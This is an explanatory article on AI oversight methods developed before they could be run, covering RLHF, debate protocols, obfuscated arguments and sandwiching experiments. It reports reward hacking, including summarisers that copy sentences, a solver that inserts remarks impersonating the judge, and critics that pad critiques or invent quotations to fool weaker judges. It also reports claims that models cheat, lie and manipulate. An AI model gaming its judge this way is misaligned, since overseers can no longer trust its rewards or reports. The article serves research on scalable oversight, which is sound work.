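# Oversight and evaluation methods developed before the compute and tooling needed to run them exist

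## What does it mean for an oversight method to come too early to be run?

An oversight method is a procedure by which people, or systems they trust, judge and correct what an AI system does, in training or in use. Researchers have described some of these methods years before anyone could carry them out as intended, because computers were too slow, the necessary software or devices did not exist, or the AI systems of the day were not good enough for the method to apply. The same is true of some evaluations, which are tests of what an AI system can do or tends to do. One well-documented case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on a reward learned from people's choices between outputs. In 2017 researchers could use it on simulated robots and Atari games, and by 2022 OpenAI was using it to make language models follow instructions.

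### Models, rewards and judges

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training. Large models have billions of them. Developers begin with pretraining, which adjusts the parameters until the model predicts a very large body of existing text well. A pretrained model can write fluently and still be unhelpful, because predicting the next word of a web page is a different goal from doing what a user asks, as Ouyang, Wu and colleagues point out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022).

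Reinforcement learning is one way to close that gap. Each output the model produces gets a number called the reward, and an algorithm changes the model's parameters to make high-reward outputs more likely. In an Atari game, the score can serve as the reward. An essay or a piece of advice has no score, so a person or model, called the judge, has to decide how good it is. Researchers worry about cases where the judge is weaker than the model that gave the answer.

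A judge's mistakes do more damage in training than in an exam, because the algorithm steers the model towards whatever the judge wrongly rewards. Reward hacking means raising the reward by exploiting errors in how it is assigned, without doing the task better. 80,000 Hours' *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who co-invented RLHF, argued in his Hinton Lectures that present training methods produce models that want high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them.

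As models improve, they take on harder tasks, but the difficulty of the tasks that people can reliably evaluate stays about the same. Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, expected RLHF to start failing when tasks become too hard for people to evaluate. His example was a language model that writes an entire code base. People already miss many bugs in code that other people write, and they would miss subtle ones in the model's code. But checking a bug that somebody has pointed out is much easier than finding it, so a second model could search for bugs and a person could confirm them. This is one form of scalable oversight, which is meant to keep working when the system is better at the task than its supervisor. Leike conceded that checking is not always easier (encrypting a message is easier than breaking the encryption) and claimed only that it is easier for the tasks he cared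 about.

Scalable oversight methods are especially likely to come early because they are meant for overseeing systems that outperform people. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research nonprofit Resolution, told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that the evidence so far of tolerably behaved models comes from training systems that are still below human level in many ways.

### What a method can be waiting for

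An enabling condition is something a method needs before anyone can run it as intended. The most familiar kind is computing power. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), training a single mid-sized model with reinforcement learning took about 320 GPU-days, equivalent to one graphics processor running for 320 days.

An oversight method can also depend on software tools. For *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and game players in a software environment for Atari games, where a program can build up thousands of hours of practice.

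Hardware is a separate condition and means physical devices built for the method. Tom Milton, who runs the British hardware lab Amodo Design, works on tools for verifying a US–China agreement to pause AI training. He told 80,000 Hours that custom devices for this take a long time to produce because engineers must design them, test their security, let both sides attack them and then manufacture them before anyone can rely on them.

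Some methods can't be run until models are capable enough. In debate, two models argue against each other before a judge, which requires models that can sustain an argument. Irving told 80,000 Hours that current models can't do this for more than a few turns.

Finally, a method may lack the data or human labour it needs. When Ouyang and colleagues began, customers rarely sent instructions to OpenAI's models because the models did not follow them well, so the team had to pay people to write instructions for the first round of training.

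"Too early" can also mean that nobody can run the method at all, that it runs only on toy problems, or that it runs but is too expensive. All three applied to RLHF in 2017, depending on the task and the version of the method. Nobody could run it on open-ended requests in plain language, because no model of the time could write answers worth comparing. It did run on Atari games, but those were toy problems. In the most direct version, a person supplies the reward for everything the system does, which Christiano and colleagues judged prohibitively expensive for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Researchers can learn from how a method fails on toy problems, but they can only argue about a method that nobody can run.

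### How RLHF works

The core of the procedure has stayed the same since 2017:

1. The model produces pairs of outputs. In 2017 these were video clips, one to two seconds long, of a robot or a game. In later work they were different answers to the same prompt.
2. A person picks the better of the two. Christiano and colleagues asked for choices because people found it much easier to compare consistently than to give consistent scores.
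3. A separate neural network, the reward model, learns to predict the choices.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the original model to score highly with the reward model, which can rate any number of outputs without a person present. People then compare some of the new outputs, and the cycle repeats.

The reward model gives each output a score *r*. The formula that connects scores to choices comes from a 1952 statistical model by Bradley and Terry:

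$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

The prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the scores are equal, the model predicts an even split. If A leads by 1, it predicts that people choose A about 73 percent of the time, and if A leads by 2, about 88 percent. Chess ratings work on the same principle. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters to minimise the sum, over all recorded choices, of −log *P*(the choice the person made), so a confident wrong prediction adds far more to the sum than a less confident one. For a video clip, *r* is the sum of the scores for each moment. The 2017 version also assumed a 10 percent chance that the person had answered at random, since people make slips even when the right choice is obvious.

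### From simulated robots to language models

The idea of learning rewards from human preferences was already several years old in 2017. Earlier researchers had applied it to very small problems, such as systems with four degrees of freedom, using hand-coded features. Christiano and colleagues replaced those features with deep neural networks, so modern RLHF is itself an old method that needed better tools.

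Simulated robots trained with 700 human comparisons per task nearly matched robots trained on the true reward. Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons, the system learned a good deal on most of the seven games and did better than ordinary reinforcement learning on one, but it never got past the first level of Qbert, possibly because short clips of that game confuse the people judging them. The most persuasive result is probably that 900 comparisons, made in under an hour, taught a simulated one-legged robot to do repeated backflips, a behaviour for which nobody had a reward function. People also had to keep making comparisons during training. When the team collected them all at the start, one Pong player learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies.

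Labour and computing power were not the obstacle at this scale. Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 for computing and $36 for five hours of human work at the US minimum wage. A follow-up, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), added recordings of people playing to the comparisons but still used only games.

The missing condition was model ability, because people express complicated goals in language and no language model was yet good enough to learn from that kind of feedback. Dario Amodei, a co-author of the 2017 paper who now heads the AI company Anthropic, recalled on the Dwarkesh Podcast that models before OpenAI's GPT-1 learned from narrow collections of text, and that GPT-1 learned from fan fiction. He has also said that OpenAI scaled up its language models because the existing ones were not smart enough for RLHF,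 so by his account the people who wanted the method helped build the models it needed. A colleague has said that another motive was to forecast AI progress.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, made the move to language with a version of GPT-2 that had 774 million parameters. They changed the method in two ways. Both the model in training and the reward model now started from a pretrained language model, so neither had to learn English from the comparisons. And they subtracted a penalty from the reward for drifting away from the original model:

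$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is the answer, π is the probability that the model being trained assigns to that answer, ρ is the probability that the original model assigned to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps the text coherent and keeps the model's outputs similar to the ones that people chose between in the reward model's training data.

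Training a model to continue a passage in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style took only 5,000 comparisons, and people preferred its text to the original model's 86 percent of the time. Summaries went less well. After 60,000 comparisons the models had become "smart copiers", in the paper's phrase, which lifted whole sentences from the source. The labellers preferred the results to summaries written by people. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers were checking for copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy, and that the models had learned to pass it. The models were now capable enough, and the weak point was the quality of human judgement.

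Stiennon and colleagues spent most of their effort on the quality of their labels. They trained their labellers, answered questions in a shared chat room and monitored agreement until labellers agreed with researchers on 77 percent of pairs, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with each other. They also switched from collecting comparisons continuously to gathering them in large batches between rounds of training. The released dataset holds 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to the human-written ones 61 percent of the time, against 43 percent for a model ten times its size that had only imitated human summaries. Longer summaries accounted for some of the feedback models' advantage, but not most of it. This version was expensive, requiring thousands of hours of labelling on top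 of the computing bill. When the team trained harder against an early reward model, people's opinion of the summaries first rose and then fell, until high predicted scores went with worse summaries.

By 2022, RLHF was being used to train models on whatever requests customers typed. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who wrote model answers for about 13,000 training prompts and ranked the models' outputs for about 33,000. They ranked four to nine answers at once, which yielded 6 to 36 pairs per prompt and so more data per hour of labour. Training then ran on another 31,000 prompts with no human labels. Labellers preferred the resulting InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, and preferred the full-sized InstructGPT to GPT-3 85 percent of the time. This test favours InstructGPT because the labellers' own choices had shaped it, but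 a separate group who had supplied no training data ranked the models similarly. The RLHF training of the largest model still took substantial computing, at 60 petaflop/s-days, but this was under 2 percent of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3.

### RLHF in 2026

Resolution's founding announcement calls RLHF "today's primary alignment technique" and also credits Irving with helping to establish RLHF, so the description is not neutral. Developers have meanwhile changed parts of the procedure. *InstructionCP* (2024) lists several variants that do without a separate reward model. Direct Preference Optimization adjusts the language model directly on the recorded choices, using a loss built from the same Bradley–Terry formula, and Kahneman-Tversky Optimization needs only a label of desirable or undesirable for each output. Anthropic went further with constitutional AI, which Amodei described to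 the Council on Foreign Relations as training systems to follow a set of principles instead of using human feedback.

The difficulty that Leike described in 2023 remains. Irving told 80,000 Hours that the leading companies now plan to rely on some mixture of character training, scalable oversight and close monitoring, and that nobody has a strong argument that the mixture will work for systems beyond human level. According to 80,000 Hours' summary, Christiano thinks that penalising models for cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly, and that no available fix is reliable yet. RLHF matured for tasks that people can judge, but for harder tasks it is at best a component of other methods, several of which are still early.

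RLHF is encouraging but perhaps unrepresentative evidence that early work is worthwhile. Researchers could run it on some system from the start, and they could spot a bad design after a day of training. Ouyang and colleagues even present their success as a reason to improve current systems "instead of focusing abstractly on aligning AI systems that don't yet exist". Researchers can't correct a method this way if nobody can run it, and three questions about such methods remain open. Can researchers work out an oversight method or an evaluation before the means to run it exist? How can anyone tell whether a method lacks an enabling condition or is simply wrong? What distinguishes the methods that later became usable from those that did not?

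## What happened to debate, proposed in 2018 for models that did not yet exist?

Debate is the best-documented oversight method that researchers developed before anyone could run it as intended. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue in plain language in front of a human judge. Machines were then far worse than humans at free dialogue, and their dialogue was hard even to evaluate, so the early work used mathematics, pictures and people playing the parts of the models.

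### The 2018 proposal

The simplest version of the game has four steps:

1. Two copies of a model see the same question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. A person reads the exchange and decides which debater gave the most true and useful information.
4. The winner gains what the loser loses, and reinforcement learning trains the model to win.

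After training, users need only the answer, since the debates exist to produce a reward.

Suppose the debate is about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that the passport for Bali won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an express service takes two weeks. The debate follows a single line of argument until it reaches a point the judge can settle, so the judge doesn't have to weigh everything about both places. Irving and colleagues based the proposal on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game, but said only experiments could show whether this holds in a given setting.

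### What the mathematics promised

They supported the claim with an analogy from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources a computer needs to solve them. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length. NP contains the problems for which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, just as a finished sudoku is easy to check, even if finding the proof takes far longer. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs, such as perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. Most computer scientists think PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

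Now put a polynomial-time program *H* in the human judge's place. If *H* has to answer questions alone, it can handle P. If one powerful system supplies an answer with evidence and *H* only checks it, the pair can handle NP, which is roughly the position of a person who rates outputs in RLHF. In a debate about a question *q*, Alice can win when this formula is true:

$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots) = 1$$

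The symbol ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". The formula therefore means that Alice has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on until *H* decides in her favor. With polynomially many turns and perfect play, such formulas can express every problem in PSPACE.

A debate about counting prime numbers shows how little the judge has to do. Alice states how many primes there are below a 100-bit number, and how many of them are in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must also be wrong, and Bob picks a half that she got wrong. Alice then splits that half the same way, and Bob picks again. After about 100 rounds only one number is left, and the judge tests whether it is prime. Checking every number in the original range would take about 2¹⁰⁰ tests.

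This proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that Bob always knows which half contains the error. The second assumption later caused most of the problems. Irving and colleagues presented the result as an analogy and did not expect real systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

### An experiment with handwritten digits

The 2018 paper's one formal experiment used images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, instead of language. Two debaters saw an image hidden from the judge. One claimed the true digit and the other a false one, and they took turns revealing single pixels, up to four or six in total. The judge was a small neural network that had learned to recognise digits from a few random pixels. A search program, rather than a trained model, chose the debaters' moves, trying 10,000 continuations before each one.

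With six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4 percent of the time. With six pixels chosen in debate, the honest side won on 88.9 percent of the images, and it got credit for an image only if it beat all nine possible lies. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2 and 85.2 percent. These results depend on requiring the liar to name its digit in advance. When the liar could change its answer as pixels appeared, the honest side won only 74.4 percent of the time with six pixels and 59.7 percent with four.

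The experiment shows that competition can select informative evidence for a weak judge. It offers little support for debate in language, because a pixel cannot be false or ambiguous. No system available in 2018 could outperform a person on most tasks, so Irving and colleagues gave the debaters information that the judge lacked, a shortcut that later experimenters adopted.

OpenAI's 2018 announcement of the proposal, *AI safety via debate*, came with a web page where people could play a similar game. Two players argued over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, and each could reveal one pixel. In informal play the honest side usually won.

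### The fault that human debaters found

Debate worked less well on harder questions. In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI that included Beth Barnes, Christiano and Irving had people debate physics problems before judges who didn't know the subject. One question was whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The team aimed for more than 90 percent correct verdicts, with each judge taking at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, *Writeup*, 2020). They preferred this target to a statistically significant lead over some baseline because they wanted honesty to have an obvious, systematic advantage.

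Free-form debates did not reach the target, even with clever and motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters dodged questions, pretended not to understand them and steered the discussion away from the weak parts of their case. The team responded with a recursive format, in which debaters break an argument into claims and spend the next round on one disputed claim. Dishonest debaters then kept their 250-character statements ambiguous and later insisted that they had meant whatever suited them.

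Cross-examination was the remedy for that. It lets a debater question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate, before the opponent knew which claim would be attacked. A liar must then settle every detail in advance or risk contradicting the copy. This is easy to arrange with a language model but awkward with people, so the researchers devised approximations such as teams of two. In theory, cross-examination expands the class of problems debate can resolve from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes problems whose proofs are exponentially long.

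The team had no remedy for the next problem, which Barnes and Christiano (2020) call the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update*. A dishonest debater can present a long argument containing an error that neither side can locate. Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a number known to have prime factors although nobody has found them. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of the claims is false but can't say which, because knowing would help to factor the number.

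Barnes and Christiano did not expect this particular example to defeat debate, since a judge might learn to distrust arguments that look like it. They worried more about the physics questions they had been studying because, as far as they could tell, they could build an obfuscated argument for every one. To build one, a debater picks a plausible subclaim that would have about an even chance of being true if the answer were wrong, argues that it supports the answer, and repeats. If ten such claims were independent, the chance that all of them were true would be about one in a thousand. The honest debater could therefore be nearly certain that the argument failed without being able to identify a false claim.

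A judge cannot reject an argument for being long, because honest arguments are often long too. In the honest arguments the team wrote out, the judge often needed to be at least 99 percent confident about an individual step, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable. They concluded that debate could be relied on only when an argument is small enough to search for errors, or robust enough to hold despite a few. They believed no such argument exists for many important decisions.

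The team did all of this without a language model. They did not need one to find the fault, because it lay in the rules of the game and in the assumption of unlimited computing power. I consider this the clearest success of early work on debate, although the result was a reason to doubt the method.

### Two replies from theory

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) dropped the assumption that the honest debater has unlimited computing power. In its basic protocol, one debater writes out a complete argument, the other identifies one step as wrong, and a person checks only that step. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is. The honest debater needs only polynomial time to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

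Human judgement varies, so a second version uses probabilities. Suppose a model reviewing the research on caffeine and learning excludes a study as flawed. It also has to predict the probability that a person would agree, say 75 percent. If the opponent objects, human raters look at the study, and the first model wins if close to 75 percent of them agree. This version also has to assume that small errors in the individual probabilities cannot add up to a large error in the conclusion.

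Both versions require the debaters to predict human judgements very accurately. They also require an argument that a person could check in full, given enough time, and a debater that can write all of it down. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the last requirement is hard to meet because the form that people can check may be far too long for a model to produce, even when the model's own reasoning is short. The protocol avoids obfuscation by giving up recursion, which let a short debate stand for a very large argument.

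*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) brought recursion back and changed the second debater's task. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only has to assign them probabilities, not find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. If she is right about the direction, she earns a reward proportional to his error. The debate continues on that subclaim until it reaches something a person can judge.

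Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, one is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can say that exactly one is false and give each a 90 percent chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, so Bob is off by only 10 percentage points. If she obfuscates again in the next round, his error shrinks to about 1 point. Alice therefore gains very little by hiding an error from Bob if she cannot find it herself.

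The cost falls on honest provers, because Bob can attack a correct argument by slightly lowering many probabilities. The guarantee for honest provers therefore needs an assumption called stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong,

$$P(\text{the conclusion is wrong}) \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies find effective. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ = 4. By the same reasoning, an argument with 20 steps that must all be true has ρ = 20, since one error is enough to invalidate the conclusion, and if it falls at a random step, each step has only a 5 percent chance of being wrong.

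Alice must also be able to answer every subclaim she uses. If she has no stable argument made of such subclaims, she loses even when she is right. An honest Bob can still beat false arguments in that case, so the failure makes debate less useful but not less safe. Under the theorem, Bob need not use much more computation than Alice, but the bound includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, where *q* is the number of subclaims per round. With ten subclaims that factor is about a billion, so the guarantee is practical only for very small *q*.

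The July 2026 version of the paper also corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier one, which had defined stability with the wrong kind of probability. Three of the co-authors found and fixed the mistake. Theory done before experiment can be wrong for a while, though in this case other theorists could correct it without waiting for a model.

### Why hiding the text mattered

Meanwhile other researchers were testing simpler debates, at first between people and then between language models. Many of them used QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages of text. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results. In 2022 Parrish and colleagues had people debate for one or two turns and found no significant improvement in the judges' accuracy. In 2023 Michael and colleagues found that debate helped when the debaters were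 skilled humans, but not when they were GPT-4. In 2024 Khan and colleagues reported gains with language models when the debaters could read a passage that the judge could not. The same year a team led by Zachary Kenton had weak models judge stronger ones on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and code, and got mixed results when the judge had the same information as the debaters.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for much of this pattern. When the judge cannot see the passage, a debater can win by quoting the decisive sentence. The judge then does better because it has new evidence, and may be no better at checking arguments. The improvement shrinks when the judge can read the passage too. Experiments that use the 2018 shortcut of letting debaters know more than the judge therefore reveal little about debaters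 that reason better than the judge, which are the systems debate is meant for.

The usual comparison with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer and nobody opposes it, also made debate look better than it should have. Experimenters often told the consultant which answer to defend and made it the wrong one half the time, so a judge who always believed the consultant would score 50 percent. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) note in *Confirmation bias* that stronger consultants made judges less accurate in Khan's experiments. "Open" consultancy, where the model defends the answer it would itself give, is a fairer comparison and harder for debate to beat.

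Recchia and colleagues tried something close to debate with 192 people. GPT-4 answered difficult questions with 75 percent accuracy, and the participants knew it was right most of the time. Half of them read GPT-4's arguments for both possible answers before talking to it. Reading the arguments gave them no overall advantage, although it did improve accuracy on the questions GPT-4 had got wrong.

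### When a critic helps a judge

By 2026 researchers could test debate on hard problems without hiding information from the judge. Elasky and colleagues tested it on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. One model proposed a solution, and the same model, in the role of critic, agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, open consultancy, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

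The table shows how much the critic changed the judge's macro-F1, in percentage points. Macro-F1 averages the judge's performance on correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge cannot do well by always giving the same verdict.

| Task | Debater | Judge | Debater's solve rate | Judge's solve rate | Change with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
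| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) |

The gap in solving ability between critic and judge does not explain which pairs improved. The larger Qwen pair and the gpt-oss pair both have a gap of about 9 points, but only the Qwen pair improved. Elasky and colleagues found that the critic also had to be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge had to check what the critic said. In the pairs that did not improve, critic and judge were about equally good at telling them apart, and the judge checked much less once the critic had given its opinion, summarising that opinion instead.

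Where debate worked, it mainly kept judges from approving wrong solutions, lowering the rate of such approvals by 7 to 10 points. This matters for training because each wrong approval rewards a model for a mistake. Removing the later rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so most of the benefit came from a single critique. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. In their data, both conditions held or failed together, so it is unclear which matters more.

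### Training with debate

Elasky's team used only models that had already been trained. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind used debate as the reward in reinforcement learning, as the 2018 paper had proposed. Their model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, solved competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. In the baseline, the judge read each solution and decided whether the final answer was right. In the debate version, the model also played a critic, whose reward rose whenever the solver's fell. The team used the correct answers only for measurement, not to set the reward.

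Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge by inserting remarks that impersonated the judge or a critic. By 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of its solutions contained such remarks. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer, and the model's accuracy held near its peak.

Peak accuracy on problems outside the training set was 74.74 percent with debate and 72.63 percent without a critic. Training on the true answers gave 77.30 percent, which serves as an approximate ceiling. Performance gap recovered is the share of the distance between a weak baseline and a best-case result that a method closes:

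$$\frac{\text{method} - \text{baseline}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{baseline}} = \frac{74.74 - 72.63}{77.30 - 72.63} = \frac{2.11}{4.67} \approx 45\%$$

The improvement is about two points, which is smaller than the percentage makes it sound. The percentage is also sensitive to small errors. If debate's true peak were 73.69 percent, the lower end of its confidence interval, and the other two figures stayed the same, the share recovered would be 23 percent. Kenton and colleagues put more weight on how long accuracy lasted. On a task without known answers, developers cannot see when accuracy peaks, so they cannot stop training at that point.

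The critic also learned to hack its reward. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long text. The team then set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced the reward in proportion to any excess. The limits kept the game balanced, but they also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error properly. Kenton and colleagues think training with debate will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them in a similar way.

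Even with the limit, the critic learned to quibble over the wording of problems. Some prompts told it to confirm correct solutions, but the reward overrode them. When the team weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and the judge often accepted them. A rebuttal from the solver then helped, though it had made no difference with the normal judge. In a separate test, a critic rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth learned slowly, even though the same model could learn to recognise correct solutions well. The judge's verdicts were perhaps too noisy or too hard to change for the critic to learn from, which fits Elasky's finding that judges must check what critics tell them.

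A concurrent study by Wells and colleagues, which also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker judge, got a different result. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and reward hacking got worse. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the problems were too easy. Wells's model could already solve most of them, so the team had to weaken it by limiting its private reasoning to 768 tokens. This explanation is plausible, but it is one team's account of another's result, and the studies also differed in their models and training methods. For now, whether debate reduces reward hacking seems to depend on details that nobody has isolated.

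### Human judges and model judges

Both training studies used models as judges, whereas the original proposal was about human judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) compared the two kinds of judge. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated pairs of statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, and judges chose the statement they thought was true before and after reading the debate. The human experiments produced 507 decisions.

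Human accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent with debate (p = 0.028) and went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent with consultancy. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance.

Human judges' improvement from 41 to 57.6 percent accuracy is encouraging but weaker than it looks. The study deliberately included many people who began with false beliefs, so accuracy started below chance, and judges who ignored the debate and tossed a coin would have reached about 50 percent. The final accuracy is also far below the 90 percent that Barnes and her colleagues had wanted. The contrast with model judges is hard to interpret because GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 were already right about 85 percent of the time and had less room to improve.

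### What is still missing

The debates in these experiments were short. Kenton and colleagues trained with at most three turns, and Carro's debaters each had three turns of up to 100 words. Obfuscated arguments are a problem in long, branching disputes, so these experiments have barely tested for them. Neither Elasky's team nor Kenton's used the protocols that theorists designed to deal with them.

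The strongest results also come from mathematics, code and logic puzzles, where a program can check the answer. Researchers need checkable answers to measure whether debate works, although developers need it for tasks without them, such as open-ended research or summarising a very long document. Kenton and colleagues warn that judges may find a persuasive falsehood much harder to recognise when there is no definite answer to check it against.

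There is no public evidence that any leading developer relies on debate. In October 2026, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield wrote in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that they knew of no documented case of a frontier company using scalable oversight protocols of this kind in production. They said this in passing, in a paper on a different subject, and companies do not publish everything about how they train their models. Google DeepMind has shown that it can train a capable model with debate but has not said that it trains its products that way.

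## How can a method be studied before the systems it is meant for exist?

Nearly every debate experiment has been a stand-in experiment, a study that replaces something that doesn't exist yet with something available. People played the models, or a weak model played the human judge. The result applies to the real case only if the substitute behaves like what it replaces in the ways the method depends on. Researchers have to argue that it does, since they can't check directly.

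### Four kinds of stand-in

Irving told 80,000 Hours about three ways to "buy the future", or study a method before the systems it is meant for exist. AI companies mostly use one of them, which is to train the most advanced model they can and study it. This keeps the real training process at full scale, and the model differs from later ones only in being less capable. Applying the findings to a later model requires assuming that greater ability won't change how a model responds to the same training.

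Researchers can also design a small experiment around an obstacle they expect to meet later. Kenton and colleagues, for example, paired a capable model with a weaker judge. Such an experiment keeps the obstacle but scales down almost everything else, so it is useful only if the researchers picked the right obstacle.

Researchers can also write down a mathematical model of the future system and prove things about it. In theoretical work on debate, they kept the rules of the game and replaced the debaters with assumptions about their computing power. Irving would like a similar proof for an AI model with superhuman rules of thumb, but he said that nobody can yet prove, even in a toy setting, that scalable oversight would work for one.

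Irving and Amanda Askell argued in 2019 for a fourth substitute, using people in place of models. The debates about physics problems kept the rules and the human judge but replaced the model with a person who knew more physics than the judge. Anyone who applies the result to models has to assume that a model trained to win would find much the same tricks as people do.

### Sandwiching

In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to test oversight on existing models. Researchers choose a task at which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. One of her examples was medical advice from GPT-3, which was trained on more medical research than any doctor could read, but also on plenty of debunked research and uninformed social media posts. Researchers would test whether people with no medical training could get it to give only sound advice.

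Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, set out the procedure:

1. Non-experts try to make the model do the task reliably, by training it or questioning it. They may not consult experts or anything that experts have written.
2. They stop when they are convinced that they have succeeded.
3. Experts check the result against what the same model does under expert supervision.
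4. The researchers revise the oversight method and start again. They are looking for a method that lets non-experts succeed on the first attempt, with no expert verdict to guide them.

The design uses a real model and real people who can't tell whether its answers are right. The model knows more than these participants and stands in for a future model that would know more than anyone.

Bowman's team at Anthropic ran a simplified version. Participants could only chat with the model, a 52-billion-parameter assistant, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. Five people answered 100 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of school, university and professional exam questions. Five others answered 100 questions about QuALITY stories of around 5,000 words, with five minutes per question, too little time to read the story. Both groups then answered another 100 questions without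 the model. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| | Exam questions | Timed story questions |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, best prompting | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Person with model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Four people with model, weighted vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

Individuals working with the model closed about 40 percent of the gap between the model's best score and the expert estimate on the exam questions, and 37 percent on the stories.

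These figures exclude one person from each group. The two scored 84 and 89 percent without help, so they knew or read too much for the model to be the stronger party. Excluding them was reasonable, but Bowman and colleagues acknowledged that it makes it harder to notice when the model fails to help. The procedure is also meant to produce justified confidence, but the participants were overconfident. When the group's vote had the maximum confidence of 99 percent, it was right on only 81 percent of exam questions and 88 percent of story questions.

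Recchia and colleagues later reanalysed the transcripts and found a more serious problem. On the exam questions, participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly. A replication by Bowman's team showed the same pattern. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people often answered by themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't. A person and a model can outscore either one alone this way even if the person never notices a mistake by the model, but the advantage disappears once the model knows everything the person knows. The story questions showed no such pattern, so this explanation covers at most half of the experiment.

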